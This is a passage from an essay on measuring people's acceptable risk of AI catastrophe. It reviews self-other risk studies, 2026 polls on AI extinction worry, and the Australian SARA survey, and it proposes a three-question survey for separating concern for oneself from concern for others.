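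| Type of decision | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Relationships | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Medical | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Money, all decisions | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Money, losses only | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |

A difference of 0.55 means the average person choosing for somebody else took more risk than about 71% of people choosing for themselves. The relationship studies asked about decisions such as whether to approach a possible partner, and all of them used or adapted the same set of scenarios. In medical decisions, the average person choosing for somebody else took less risk than about 60% of people choosing for themselves. In a larger meta-analysis published in 2020, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that people overall tended to take slightly more risk for others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.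 Both reviews suggest there is no large, general difference.

A launch that could kill people is more like a medical decision than an invitation to dinner, so these results give some reason to expect people to be more careful with other people's lives than with their own. But the medical decisions were hypothetical, and participants may have given the answer that sounded responsible. In about two thirds of the financial studies, participants won real money, though usually less than ten units of the local currency. All but one of the financial studies used amounts of two or three digits at most, and Batteux and colleagues limit their conclusions about money to small outcomes. How people gamble with small amounts of a stranger's money is almost no evidence of how they would gamble with the stranger's life.

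The evidence on whether the recipient's identity matters is also inconclusive. In the medical studies, Batteux and colleagues found a significant difference when people chose for friends, relatives or others close to them, but not when they chose for strangers. They took this to mean that people are more careful with those they love. Yet the average difference was slightly larger for strangers (−0.32) than for people close to the chooser (−0.26). The difference for strangers missed significance because it came from only four results, which varied widely.

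Smaller experiments suggest that people make more moderate choices for strangers than for themselves. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, where the choices affected real recipients, cautious participants took more risk for a stranger than for themselves and bold participants took less. They made no such adjustment for friends. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, where participants choosing for strangers were less cautious about gains and less bold about losses. But in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that participants were more cautious about gains for others when they learned the odds by experience. The effect disappeared when the researchers also described the odds. Voters would have to rely on descriptions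 of the odds of human extinction, because nobody can learn them by repeated trials.

If Ann would accept a 90% risk for herself but only 60% for a stranger, she may be allowing for the stranger being less ill or less daring, so her choice doesn't reveal how much she cares about the stranger. An aggregator who wants to remove concern for others from her tolerance needs to know how much that concern affects her decision when she and the stranger share the risk. These experiments don't measure that effect, because they compare risks to the chooser with risks to somebody else.

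### Polls about how likely catastrophe is

Most polls on AI catastrophe measure how likely people think it is or how much it worries them. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Australia, Roy Morgan (2025) found that a quarter of the 1,413 people it surveyed saw a risk of extinction within twenty years.

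These answers concern how likely people think catastrophe is, not how high a probability they would accept. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two top issues. People who expect extinction but don't prioritize AI may be untroubled by the danger, as the title suggests, or they may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or they may have given the pollster an answer they don't fully believe.

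Questions about the pace of development come closer to measuring risk tolerance. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported similar unease. A preference for pausing suggests that the risk someone has in mind is higher than they would accept, but they might accept a launch if the risk were much lower. We also can't tell from the answer whether they fear for themselves, their children or humanity.

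Forced choices between policies also don't show how much risk people would accept. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that 66% preferred mandatory safety standards, while 21% preferred a ban on more powerful AI. But when the alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. These voters would accept some risk under rules they trusted. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. That question tests whether people reject AI on principle, and someone who doesn't may have a risk threshold anywhere above zero.

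The Politico poll also asked people to weigh safety against national advantage. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reported that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would take risks to keep it ahead. But people may want American leadership for their own security and income as well as out of patriotism, and the poll cannot separate these motives.

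### Surveys that name a risk

The 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians about specific risks. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a fifty-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

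The aviation standard is hard to convert into an acceptable-risk threshold because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Noetel compares current AI risk to five large airliners crashing every day, but this comparison turns one shared risk into a long series of separate accidents.

The 1% question is more informative. On Bostrom's undiscounted method, 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33% for someone with 40 years left, even ignoring the benefits of a stable climate. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, refusing at 1% makes sense only if the person considers it at least as bad as losing another 1,940 years of their own life. Concern for others could explain such a large gap, though respondents may also have doubted that AI would deliver the promised benefits. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

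Self-interest also doesn't easily explain support for a ten-year delay if AI would bring the very long lives that Bostrom imagines. On his figures, the average person has about a 22% chance of dying during those ten years and missing the benefits. The delay removes only 4.5 percentage points of risk. Most Australians may expect much less from AI than Bostrom does, or they may be willing to wait for other people's sake. SARA's published results can't separate these explanations.

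### Concern for others under another name

Even if a survey could separate the two kinds of concern, people would have a reason to change their answers if officials announced that only self-regarding ones would count. The version of Ann who dreads losing her grandchildren has a loss of 1 on her own account and another 8 on theirs. If she reports this honestly, officials ignore the 8, and the threshold for Ann, Ben and Cal is 40%. If she describes the whole loss as her own unhappiness, the threshold falls to about 32%. She could therefore block a launch with a 35% risk by describing her loss differently.

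The same tactic works in the other direction. The parent of the sick child has a self-regarding threshold of 20%, but could claim 60% by saying that life without the child would be unbearable. Neither Ann nor the parent would necessarily be lying outright, because grief does affect a person's own happiness. An official could not tell from the outside whether a woman fears her own grief or fears only for her grandchildren.

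Economists have designed voting schemes that discourage exaggeration by charging people when their answers change the result. These schemes can give Ann a reason to report the true size of her loss, but the charge depends on how much she wants to stop the launch, not on why. So she would report a loss of 9 and call it all personal. A rule that counts only self-regarding answers would therefore tend to reduce the influence of people who describe their motives honestly, while leaving others with as much influence as if everything counted.

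### Three questions instead of one

An imaginary survey shows what it would take to separate the components. It asks each person for the highest acceptable risk in three situations, with the same benefits from success each time:

1. Only you would benefit, and only you could die.
2. Only other people would benefit or die. You would forget the choice, and your own life would go on exactly as before.
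3. Everyone would benefit, and everyone could die.

Call the answers s for oneself, o for others and e for everyone. If a person's own stakes and their concern for others simply add together, e is a weighted average of s and o:

e = w × s + (1 − w) × o.

Here w is the share of everything the person has at stake that concerns their own life. Rearranging gives

w = (e − o) / (s − o).

For the Ann who dreads losing her grandchildren, s is 90%, o is zero and e is 50%. The formula gives a w of about 56%, which is correct, since her own stakes add up to 10 and her dread adds 8, and 10/18 is about 56%. The table shows her answers alongside other invented patterns.

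| Respondent | Oneself alone | Others alone | Everyone | What the pattern would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, dreading the loss of her grandchildren | 90% | 0% | 50% | Nearly half of what she has at stake concerns others |
| Ann, indifferent to everyone else | 90% | No preference | 90% | Only her own stakes affect her answer |
| Ben, caring half as much about Ann and Cal as about himself | 20% | 50% | 35% | He would take more risk for others because Ann has so much to gain |
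| Someone who dreads extinction | 20% | 20% | 3% | The end of humanity matters beyond the deaths of individuals |
| Someone who requires consent | 20% | 0% | 0% | They refuse to endanger others for any benefit |

The person who dreads extinction answers 20% for a risk to themselves alone, 20% for a risk to others alone and 3% for a risk to everyone. These answers don't fit the formula, which puts the third between the first two. Other people would survive the first outcome and the respondent would survive the second, so only the third answer can include a special aversion to everyone dying. An answer for everyone that was higher than both of the others would be stranger. It might come from someone who would rather die with their family than leave them behind or outlive them, or who had misunderstood the question.

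A person who accepts zero risk for everyone might be enormously concerned for others, but might equally be following a rule against gambling with other people's lives. An interviewer could distinguish the two by asking whether the answer would change if everyone at risk had agreed. A person who then accepted 20% would have been objecting to the lack of consent.

The question about oneself alone doesn't remove all concern for others, because a mother who risks only her own life also risks leaving her children without her. Researchers could ask her to imagine that her children would be happy and well cared for, but she might not be able to. The question about others alone is stranger, because people would have to imagine everyone they know dying without any effect on their own lives.

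Asking all three questions together would also make it obvious to respondents which answers mattered. Researchers could hide this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries and found that people generally put safety before innovation. A version about catastrophe could vary the size of the risk, the benefits and who would die. Researchers could then estimate how much weight people give to themselves and to others without asking them about their motives. The estimates would be reasonably good for population averages but less so for individuals, because each person can make only so many choices before getting tired.

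Whoever combines the answers would still need to know how much each person has at stake. Averaging the first answers from Ann, Ben and Cal gives 40%, the same as the threshold of the sum, but only because each person's gain and loss add up to 10.
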